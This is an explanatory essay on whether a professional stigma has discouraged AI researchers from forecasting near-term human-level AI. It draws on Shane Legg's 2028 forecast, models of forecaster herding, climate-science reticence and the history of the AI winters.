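# The stigma attached to forecasting near-term human-level AI

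## What the stigma is and how it could distort forecasts

For several decades, many AI researchers thought less of colleagues who publicly predicted human-level AI within a few years or a few decades. Several researchers later said that such predictions could damage a career. More recently, people at AI companies and in AI safety groups have described the opposite pressure, where it is more awkward to defend a distant date.

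For more than twenty years, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. In 2023 he told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction". By then both expected human-level AI within five to twenty years.

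Legg's story is limited evidence of a stigma. He was recalling other people's opinions after they had come to agree with him, and he didn't mention losing a grant, job or publication because of his forecast. Hinton and Bengio may also have had good reasons, given the evidence at the time, to think he was wrong.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Definitions vary, and a forecast depends on which one it uses. Legg now distinguishes two levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (December 2025). "Minimal" AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full" AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

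In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* relayed a Financial Times report that Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. His forecast had stayed the same for two decades, though what he meant by AGI may have changed slightly. He also called it premature to say that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed. Inc. Russia reported that by late November he had raised his estimate to 65%.

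Expert surveys often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI, and forecasts for it tend to be later.

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, often given as the year by which they think it is 50% likely. A short timeline puts the arrival within about 20 years of the date of the forecast, and a long timeline puts it later. The same predicted year can therefore be a long timeline at first and a short one later. Legg's forecast of 2028 was long when he first settled on it, before 2003, and short when he repeated it in a 2011 interview.

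An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fell after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. The two main ones came in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. They are the most obvious origin of the stigma, because they gave AI researchers a reason to distrust optimists.

Stigma is the loss of standing a person suffers for holding or voicing a view, whatever the quality of the argument for it. A researcher who loses colleagues' respect for publishing a bad argument for AGI by 2030 is not stigmatized in this sense, because the loss comes from the quality of the argument.

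### Disagreement, penalty, label

People who complain of stigma and people who deny there was any both tend to confuse three things: disagreement with a forecast, a penalty for making it, and a label critics give the forecaster.

People who disagree with a forecast on its merits argue about the evidence. They may say that the trend won't continue, that the benchmark doesn't measure what the forecaster thinks, or that nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as a child does. Such disagreement can be harsh, and nearly everyone in a field can share it, without any stigma. Stigma penalizes the speaker, who may lose a job offer, a grant, a publication, an invitation, or the willingness of colleagues to be seen as collaborators.

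A label is a word that sorts the speaker into a type. To call a forecast "hype" is to accuse it of overstating what AI can or will do, often for commercial gain. "Alarmist" and "doomer" are names for people who forecast grave harm from advanced AI, and "doomer" became common after 2022. Labels are the hardest of these to interpret. Calling a forecast "hype" may be a fair point about incentives when the forecaster is a chief executive raising money, but not when the forecaster is a doctoral student with nothing to sell. Some people also accept their label cheerfully and lose nothing by it.

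It helps to distinguish stigma from disagreement on the merits by asking whether the speaker would have been penalized less for a later date reached with the same evidence and argument. For example, two researchers might extrapolate the same trend in computing power with equal care, but one arrives at 2035 and the other at 2090 because they make different assumptions about how much computation a brain-like system needs. If colleagues attack the assumption in both papers, they are disagreeing on the merits. If they argue with the researcher who predicted 2090 but laugh at the one who predicted 2035, they are penalizing the second researcher for the date itself.

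The test is hard to apply, because part of what feels like stigma to the speaker is ordinary inference by the audience. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before accepting a more surprising claim, and after two AI winters an early date was the more surprising claim. A listener can strongly doubt a forecast and still fully respect the forecaster. But people also judge competence by what a person finds believable, so someone who asserts what a listener thinks almost impossible will reasonably lose some standing with that listener. The test can detect the stigma that remains, where a poor argument for a distant date passes without comment while a better argument for a near one harms the speaker's standing.

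At a company whose staff expect AGI in three years, one can also ask the reverse question, which is whether a colleague's argument for AGI in 2060 would have hurt their reputation less if it had concluded 2029 instead.

### Silence, shading and exit

If a penalty exists, it can distort what the public hears in three ways. People with the unwelcome view may keep quiet, they may give a later date than they believe, or they may leave the field or never join it. Economists worked out much of the theory of the first two long before anyone applied it to AI.

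In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He extends the idea to what people claim to know, which is closer to the case of a forecast. In his account, each person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the expected social penalty, which shrinks as more people speak. Each researcher who stays silent therefore makes the view look rarer and raises the expected penalty for others. If a few prominent people do speak, those who were nearly willing may join them, and opinion can seem to turn suddenly although private beliefs have hardly changed. An observer who sees a field shift within a few months can't tell from the speed alone whether researchers responded to new evidence or became more willing to say what they already believed.

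While the silence lasts, it produces pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured this among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, then guessed what share of their peers would agree. The guesses were far from the real answers on many topics, and one of the largest errors was an overestimate of how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore make a bold opinion seem more common than it is, as well as less common. The paper quotes the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that received wisdom often rests on "what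 most people think most people think".

Shading is subtler, because a shaded forecast still looks sincere. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who decide in turn whether to invest and care what the labour market thinks of their ability. Able managers receive real information about the project, so they tend to see the same thing, while poor managers receive noise. A manager who departs from the one before him therefore looks more likely to be a poor one. If both invest and lose money, the market partly excuses them, since bad luck could have misled two able managers at once. The second manager may therefore copy the first even when his own information points the other way. This reputational herding can arise from a wish to look competent, without any intent to deceive.

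*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes how forecasters who want to seem talented can move their forecasts towards the common view, even when nobody is hostile to other views. In an invented example, the common view is 2060, and a researcher has private evidence which, taken alone, points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2045. An audience that expects honesty will infer from that forecast that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she thinks 2045 is the likeliest date, so she expects evidence pointing to 2030 to look badly off once the truth is known. She would seem more talented if people believed her evidence had pointed to 2045. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast a date halfway between 2045 and 2060, so she says 2052, seven years closer to the common view than her honest forecast.

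An audience that knows a forecaster is skewing her dates will stop taking them at face value. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen derive, forecasts then become imprecise instead of skewed. One would expect answers such as "many decades away."

Their model assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known and that somebody checks the forecast against it. That assumption is weak for AGI, because most of the people who might judge a 1995 forecast of AGI in 2060 will have retired by then. Without an outcome, an audience can judge a forecast by little except how close it is to everyone else's, so forecasters should feel more pressure to stay near the consensus.

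Exit differs from both in that nobody misstates anything. Michael and colleagues describe a mild version, in which an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects the community not to value it and reviewers to reject it. If enough people who expect AGI soon do this, or choose another profession, those who remain can all report their opinions honestly and the average forecast will still be later than if the others had stayed. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who enter a field, join a company or answer a survey differ from those who do not. An anonymous questionnaire can get around silence and shading but not exit, because the missing people never receive it.

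The same pressures can just as easily push forecasts earlier. Where most colleagues expect AGI within a few years, someone who expects it in 2060 keeps quiet, and someone who privately thinks 2045 says "the 2030s, probably". Ottaviani and Sørensen also give a reason for overshooting. In a winner-take-all contest, where only the best forecast earns a prize, forecasters benefit from standing apart from the crowd, since a correct guess that everybody shares wins little. Much of the attention that a startling date attracts resembles such a prize.

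Hiring can also select for people who are open to the idea of AGI. Legg told TIME that he used to raise the arrival of AGI with job applicants to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable with it. This was sensible for a company whose goal was AGI, but it makes the opinions of the people he hired weak evidence of what a neutral expert would think.

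Speakers may also choose urgent language on purpose. In October 2026, the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Nothing in this suggests that he misstated a date. But his published estimate, which was five to ten years in December 2025, had fallen to two or three, and outsiders can't tell how much of that change, if any, reflects this aim rather than new evidence.

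### The closest parallel: climate science

Climate scientists have argued about this problem for longer, and with better data. James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, started the argument with *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007). While testifying in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California's air regulator, he had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name even one glaciologist who agreed publicly. He couldn't on the spot, though he knew from conversations and e-mails that relevant scientists were deeply concerned.

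He offered several pieces of evidence that this silence had a cause. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist were treated as more authoritative, and it seemed to him that those who preached caution did better at getting research money. After Hansen published his own paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised specific parts of the paper. Losing the funding was a penalty in the full sense, but it is less clear whether it passes the test, because the department may just have thought those parts were wrong, and the account is Hansen's own.

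Hansen's best evidence is a 1989 report in *Science* by the journalist Richard Kerr, on a conference whose participants were annoyed with Hansen for telling Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. They told Kerr that if there were a secret ballot, most of those present would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was saying things they were "reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr's report recorded, at the time and in the participants' own words, both what they believed privately and what they were willing to say publicly. Hansen still conceded that he could not see how to prove reticence about ice sheets.

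James Hansen's critics had arguments as well as discomfort. His estimate of about five metres of sea-level rise this century assumed that ice sheets would add one centimetre in the decade from 2005 and that this contribution would double every ten years, and he admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. In a 2008 discussion at RealClimate, a climate-science blog, researchers who had tried to put an upper limit on the rise replied that very high rates were reasonable to ponder, but that one should not present such a hypothesis as a supported theory before testing it. A news report carried by BioEd Online described something closer to personal disapproval, with scientists dismayed by what they saw as his impatience with the caution inherent in science. Cases like this are hard to classify because the same paper drew both disagreement on the merits and disapproval of the man.

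If scientists shade their forecasts, the forecasts should miss in a consistent direction. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) looked for this pattern in existing comparisons of the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what happened afterwards. It found that, on balance, the projections were about right or too mild, and it called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". The panel's 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of under 2 mm a year, but the rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm. Arctic summer ice also shrank much faster than the models had projected. The exceptions came mostly from the panel's first report, whose projections of both temperature and sea level were too high.

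The study's evidence on why scientists understate their forecasts comes from history and interviews. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and the hole did not form. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, one government scientist implied that it was "Chicken Little research", and a NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to IPCC reports, thought that industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more careful.

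Herding alone should pull estimates towards the average from both sides, so it can't explain why misses fall mostly on the mild side. For that, scientists must face a greater penalty for one kind of error than for the other. Brysse and colleagues trace the difference to scientists' own values as well as to outside attack. Researchers prize restraint, so they are suspicious of a peer's dramatic conclusion even where no industry or party has a stake. The paper's example is the long resistance to the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, which the palaeontologist Dale Russell put down to his colleagues' preference for "minimum astonishment".

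The case is suggestive but not proven. The researchers acknowledge that the scored projections are a small part of all those made, and that honest predictions may lag behind a system whose change is accelerating. Several IPCC authors told them that leaving rapid ice loss out of the 2007 figures was the best judgment available.

The parallel with AI also fails in one important way. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable pressure from environmentalists on scientists for being too undramatic. AI forecasters have faced pressure from both sides, and different audiences have sometimes pushed the same forecaster in opposite directions. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI's arrival against measurements, either, as scientists can check sea-level projections against tide gauges.

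### What counts as evidence

There are four kinds of evidence on AI forecasts, each with a different weakness. Recollections, like Legg's, give the most detail about motives but are the least reliable on facts. People who were mocked for forecasts that proved right enjoy talking about it, while those whose forecasts proved wrong rarely give interviews about being mocked.

Documents of the time, such as papers, e-mails, reviews and news reports, show exactly what was said and when. They seldom record what someone decided not to say, and a rude sentence in a magazine shows that a label was used but not that anyone lost anything by it. Kerr's report is a valuable exception.

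Surveys reach people who would never speak on the record, and anonymity makes candour less risky. But the results depend on who answers. Michael and colleagues received 327 responses from their target group, about 5% of those eligible, and 58% of the respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. The results also depend on how questions are worded, as with HLMI and AGI.

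Forecasts that others have since checked against events are the only evidence that doesn't depend on people being honest about the past. For AI, these are mostly forecasts of smaller milestones, because people still dispute whether AGI has arrived. If the forecast dates turned out to be too late, that would be equally consistent with a stigma against predicting early dates and with researchers sincerely underestimating how much AI would improve with more computing power.

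## AI researchers after the AI winters, 1973–2009

The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s talked freely about building a machine as capable as a person, and some gave dates. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty. He also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." Few of their successors made such predictions, and some came to avoid the term "artificial intelligence."

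Part of the later embarrassment came from forecasts that were repeated without their qualifications or may never have been made. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, traced the famous ones to their original sources. Simon's best-known line, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, comes from a 1960 passage in which he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face service. In 1970 a *Life* magazine article, which mistakenly gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal.

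Early researchers also disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. Many researchers therefore already held long timelines before the first AI winter gave them a reason to hide short ones.

### Two collapses

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, cut its spending on academic AI around the same time.

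Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The computer maker DEC used one, R1, to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about such products and had little to do with human-level AI. The excitement still worried people who remembered the 1960s. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that when money for AI had been scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". By his account, the need for grants had led researchers to forecast earlier dates, the opposite of the stigma's effect.

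Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel held by the field's main American society, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They feared that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, leading funders to cut budgets and ending serious research. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, told colleagues to prevent this by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". According to an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines, computers specialised for AI programs, still collapsed in 1987, and the US Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI in 1988. Expert systems had declined by the early 1990s.

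McDermott's call for discipline is the closest thing in these sources to a rule about what researchers should say. He was mainly concerned with overselling expert systems, and no source mentions a punishment for anyone who ignored him. But the winters explain why researchers might have wanted such a rule. When a government cuts a whole field's grants, people who never made a forecast lose money too. Researchers so had reason to resent a colleague's rash prediction, even if they didn't care about his reputation.

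### Avoiding the name

The most direct evidence of self-censorship is an October 2005 *New York Times* article by John Markoff on AI's recovery, published days after a Stanford robot car won DARPA's race across the Nevada desert. Markoff reported that at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they were afraid of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers.

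Markoff attributes researchers' avoidance of the term "artificial intelligence" to fear for their reputations rather than doubt about the technology, so his article is better evidence of stigma than pessimistic forecasts are. But the term covered the whole field, and avoiding it did not show what a researcher believed about timelines. A researcher who called her work "machine learning" to reassure a grant committee may have expected human-level AI in 2020 or in 2200. Markoff was also describing the past, and he did not say how many researchers avoided the term or what had happened to anyone who kept using it.

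In the same season, AAAI's *AI Magazine* published Nils Nilsson's paper "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" Nilsson had worked in AI since the 1960s. The title shows that he expected colleagues to scoff at the subject, and its joke depends on readers recognising that reaction.

Nilsson then took the subject seriously and proposed replacing Turing's test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test", in which it must do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. In the passage that the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, reproduced in *Robo Habilis*, he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. Later in the paper, as MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out, Nilsson relaxed the condition, so that machines need only have the potential to automate the jobs, whether or not employers use them. (MIRI, the Machine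 Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.) He proposed starting with a system that had few built-in abilities and could be taught any job, rather than building a special-purpose program for each one.

Nilsson thought colleagues had drifted away from this goal out of a concern for respectability. One result, he wrote, was that researchers concentrated on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, and moved away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence. McDermott had expressed the same worry in 1976, when he wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and therefore close to crackpottery.

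Unlike Markoff's article, Nilsson's complaint supports the claim that stigma affected what researchers chose to work on. If he was right, stigma distorted the field by driving researchers away from human-level AI. But he was also arguing for a change of direction, and blaming the field's choices on timidity helped his case. Many of his colleagues could have replied that they worked on narrow problems because they could solve them.

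### Ridicule and hospitality

Outsiders could be blunt about the field's record. In "A.I. Gone Awry" (*Skeptic*, 2006), Peter Kassan wrote that half a century of work on human-level AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures", and he compared the goal to a mirage. He argued that nobody had managed to model the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons, although scientists had studied it for 40 years. He also estimated that a program with one line of code for each synapse in the human cortex would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and, at the lowest error rates on record, would contain some 20 trillion errors.

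Kassan's argument is weak where it assumes that engineers would have to write and check all of that complexity. He noticed that the program might be simple and the complexity might lie in the data, but he dismissed the distinction as unimportant. Modern neural networks depend on it, since a fairly short program adjusts billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Still, his error was about the merits, and he also had a fair complaint about dates. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by typing in what people know, and he forecast that it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. In 2002 Cyc's website still quoted him as standing "on the threshold of success".

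Lenat was an obvious candidate for exclusion over missed dates, but *AI Magazine* still published his retrospective, "The Voice of the Turtle: Whatever Happened to AI?", in 2008. It grew out of a talk at a Stanford symposium two years earlier and listed ten things that had delayed strong AI. The audience for the talk included former AI researchers, and he joked that some of them had given up or redefined the problem.

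Kassan's article contains another counterexample, Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot. In March 2005 newspapers across the United States reported that he had founded a company to achieve human-level AI by studying the brain. Kassan attributed the coverage to Hawkins's wealth and reputation. Neither Hawkins, who was rich, nor Nilsson, by then an emeritus professor at Stanford, had much to fear from a grant committee. Their openness shows that the subject wasn't forbidden, but it is poor evidence of what a doctoral student could safely say.

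Money and institutional support were also available. From 2002 DARPA funded a broad programme in "cognitive systems", meaning software that could reason, learn from experience and explain itself. For the largest project, CALO, SRI International brought together several hundred researchers from 2003 to build an office assistant that would learn on the job. Ronald Brachman, who ran the DARPA office responsible, was president of AAAI for part of that time. An office assistant is much less than AGI, and researchers could join without predicting when AGI would arrive, but this was the kind of integrated, general work that Nilsson thought respectable researchers were avoiding.

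Researchers also held workshops on how to measure human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. After a further meeting in Knoxville that October, twelve researchers wrote a roadmap towards AGI, a term that a few people had begun using for the old goal of human-level AI. In the roadmap, which *AI Magazine* published as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), they wrote that the field had "largely settled" for narrow systems. They had more reason than most to complain of stigma, yet they thought the greatest obstacle, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results.

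### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked them to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect of machines with human-level abilities. They talked for several months by e-mail and phone, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. In July Horvitz and Selman moderated a public session on the study at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest meetings.

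The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), followed in August. It described the panel as sceptical overall about a "coming singularity", about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup suggested outreach to tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists were comfortable.

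Horvitz and Selman didn't spell out those reasons, but came closest when they remarked that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. They also gave no date for human-level AI, although timing had been part of the assignment. Someone could expect human-level machines by 2030 and still doubt that they would rapidly improve themselves, so the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion doesn't settle the main question of this period, which is when its members expected human-level AI.

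The chairs attributed radical views to the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, and contrasted these groups with "the panel of experts". An AI researcher who privately agreed with Kurzweil could see that saying so would get him grouped with the non-experts. This social penalty is an inference from the wording, and nobody on the panel has described feeling it. The subject itself was open to discussion, and some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely one was.

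In a later slide talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no urgency. Warnings of risk had come from outside AI, and members had found them "too alarmist". About five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because machine perception had finally begun to work after more than 50 years. He added that the field hadn't predicted this and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks, the method behind it. On this account, the panellists said what they believed in 2009, were wrong about how fast the field would move, and revised their views when they saw the results.

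### A reasonable update, or a stigma?

Researchers' caution can be explained simply, without stigma. A researcher in 1990 knew that able people had twice expected too much. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that older researchers realised during the 1970s that they had expected progress far too soon, and later warned younger colleagues not to overclaim. James Allen admitted in *AI Growing Up* (1998) that researchers could be as wrong as the public about which tasks are hard for a machine, which is another reason to be less sure of any predicted date.

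Others described the narrowing of the field as ordinary scientific practice. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Nilsson's article, observed that nobody in AI claimed to cover as wide a range of human intelligence as Turing's test demands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks contradicted Nilsson in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), writing that general intelligence had always been the goal, that researchers had specialized because that was where they could make progress, and that most of them understood the goal was a long way off. The accounts by Cohen, Allen, Brooks and Kassan are evidence of low confidence. Only Markoff and Nilsson describe people changing what they said or worked on because of how others would see them, and neither names anyone who lost a job, a grant or a publication over a forecast.

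Researchers mostly stopped publishing dates for human-level AI, which a shift to later forecasts doesn't fully explain, since they could have published the later dates. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. When John McCarthy, who had named the field, gave a figure in 1977, it was "five to 500 years". Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts this kind of vagueness from forecasters who care about their reputations, but an honest forecaster who had no idea of the date would also be vague.

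The gap in the record may also be partly due to who compiled it. Contractors working with MIRI gathered the collection, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found different forecasts. Waltz does not seem to have been penalized, since he later became president of AAAI in the late 1990s and chaired one of the focus groups on the 2008–09 panel.

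Muehlhauser knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when they expected human-level AI. Without one, nobody can compare what AI researchers said publicly in those years with what they would have said anonymously.

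## The founders of DeepMind, 2002–2014

In the 2000s a few people who expected human-level AI fairly soon published the dates they had in mind. Shane Legg posted his on a public blog and reviewed it every year, which makes his forecast unusually easy to check. Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur who had once employed Legg, helped give the goal its present name, artificial general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

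### A name for the old goal

In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel later wrote, in a passage quoted in *A note on AGI as concept* (2022), that he "knew that was too controversial", so he e-mailed friends for something better. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the other suggestions less, and he popularised the term in 2007, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*

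Goertzel clearly expected hostility, but perhaps to the phrase "Real AI" rather than to short timelines. The phrase implies that everyone else's AI is fake, and a colleague with no opinion about when human-level AI would arrive could resent that.

Legg remembers a more practical motive. On the podcast episode Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he said that AI systems of the time typically did one thing, such as play poker or turn text into speech, and he wanted a name for the field of study that pursued the old ambition of a machine that could do many. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so the term needed a definition, and he now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to give one. Legg and Goertzel learned some years later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the same phrase in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology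 and security. Gubrud defined it by the kinds of mental work people do in industry and elsewhere, which Legg considers close to what he means by it today.

### The AGI conferences

Goertzel and his colleagues began a series of AGI conferences in 2008. The blog post *Forget AI, All The Cool Kids Work on AGI Now* (2009) cited his report that about 100 researchers attended the second, AGI-09, compared with about 1,000 at the previous year's AAAI conference. Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate, said some researchers preferred the smaller meeting because the leading AI conferences and journals favoured work that extended established techniques and had "a high entry barrier" for more speculative approaches.

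Hutter was complaining about how reviewers treated new methods, not forecast dates. A reviewer who prefers a measured improvement to a sketch of a thinking machine may just be judging the evidence, but this can feel like stigma to the researcher who wrote the sketch.

The mainstream didn't shut this community out. In 2007 *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's most respected journals, published a paper by Goertzel on human-level AGI and the singularity (summarised in Proulx, 2007). Goertzel was responding to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and to a critique of it by Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel on the AI winter. Also in 2007, Goertzel visited Google and talked with Peter Norvig, its director of research. People kept telling him that Google must be building an AGI in secret, and in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) he explained why he doubted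 it. Google hosted the AGI conference at its headquarters in 2011, and Oxford University hosted it in 2012, when the organisers accepted 34 of 80 submitted papers.

Goertzel was short of money, however. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) he wrote that his company, Novamente, could pay for only a little work on OpenCog, his AGI project, by improving it during commercial jobs. Enthusiasts often asked him what it would take to go really fast, and he said his answer had barely changed in five years. Funders may have been embarrassed by AGI, or they may have doubted that OpenCog would work, which is a good reason not to fund it.

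Not everyone at these conferences expected AGI soon, either. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of specialists at the AGI-09 conference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the 21 respondents gave median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test. Asking them to imagine $100 billion in extra funding moved their dates by only a few years, though a typo meant that some were asked to imagine $1 billion. A median of 2040 was a long timeline in 2009, and about 12 years later than Legg's date, if passing the Turing test is roughly equivalent to human-level AI.

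### Legg's forecast

Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He came to believe that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would then become increasingly valuable, so people would look harder for them, and each improvement would in turn make additional computing power and data more valuable. He calculated that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then, and eventually AGI.

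Legg made his fullest statement at the time in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). He predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 (one first did so on the standard test in 2022) and concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Neuroscientists had told him that within ten years they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain, or how it learns from reward. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack", but guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods, including early deep learning, would be able to fill its role in an AGI.

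On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or single likeliest year, of 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Those figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2027 and a 90% chance by about 2036. In his LessWrong interview that year, he had given 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. His 50% date was therefore nearly the same in both forecasts, but his 90% date differed by about 14 years.

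Legg's later account of the forecast is slightly simpler than the record. TIME reported that he had made the 2028 prediction more than two decades earlier. In the 2009 post, however, he said that his prediction had been 2025 for the last ten years. He arrived at 2028 that December, when he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically and found that the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up. The difference is only three years, and the documents largely support his account.

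In the 2011 post Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of these abilities, but nobody seems to have combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handled text, images, video games and actions, came in 2022. Legg's forecast was a few years too early, or roughly right if separate systems count.

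He told Patel in 2023 that he still put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028 and wouldn't be surprised if it took longer. He expected somebody in 2029 to tell him he had been wrong, although he had only ever said 50%. In December 2025 he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and was "probably about two or so". He added that people who give him different dates are often using different definitions, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

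Legg wrote on Twitter that AGI, meaning better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, was not too far off. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that he seriously doubted it. He also accused Legg of subtly redefining AGI in a way that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two had publicly discussed a year earlier. This was legitimate criticism of the forecast and its terms.

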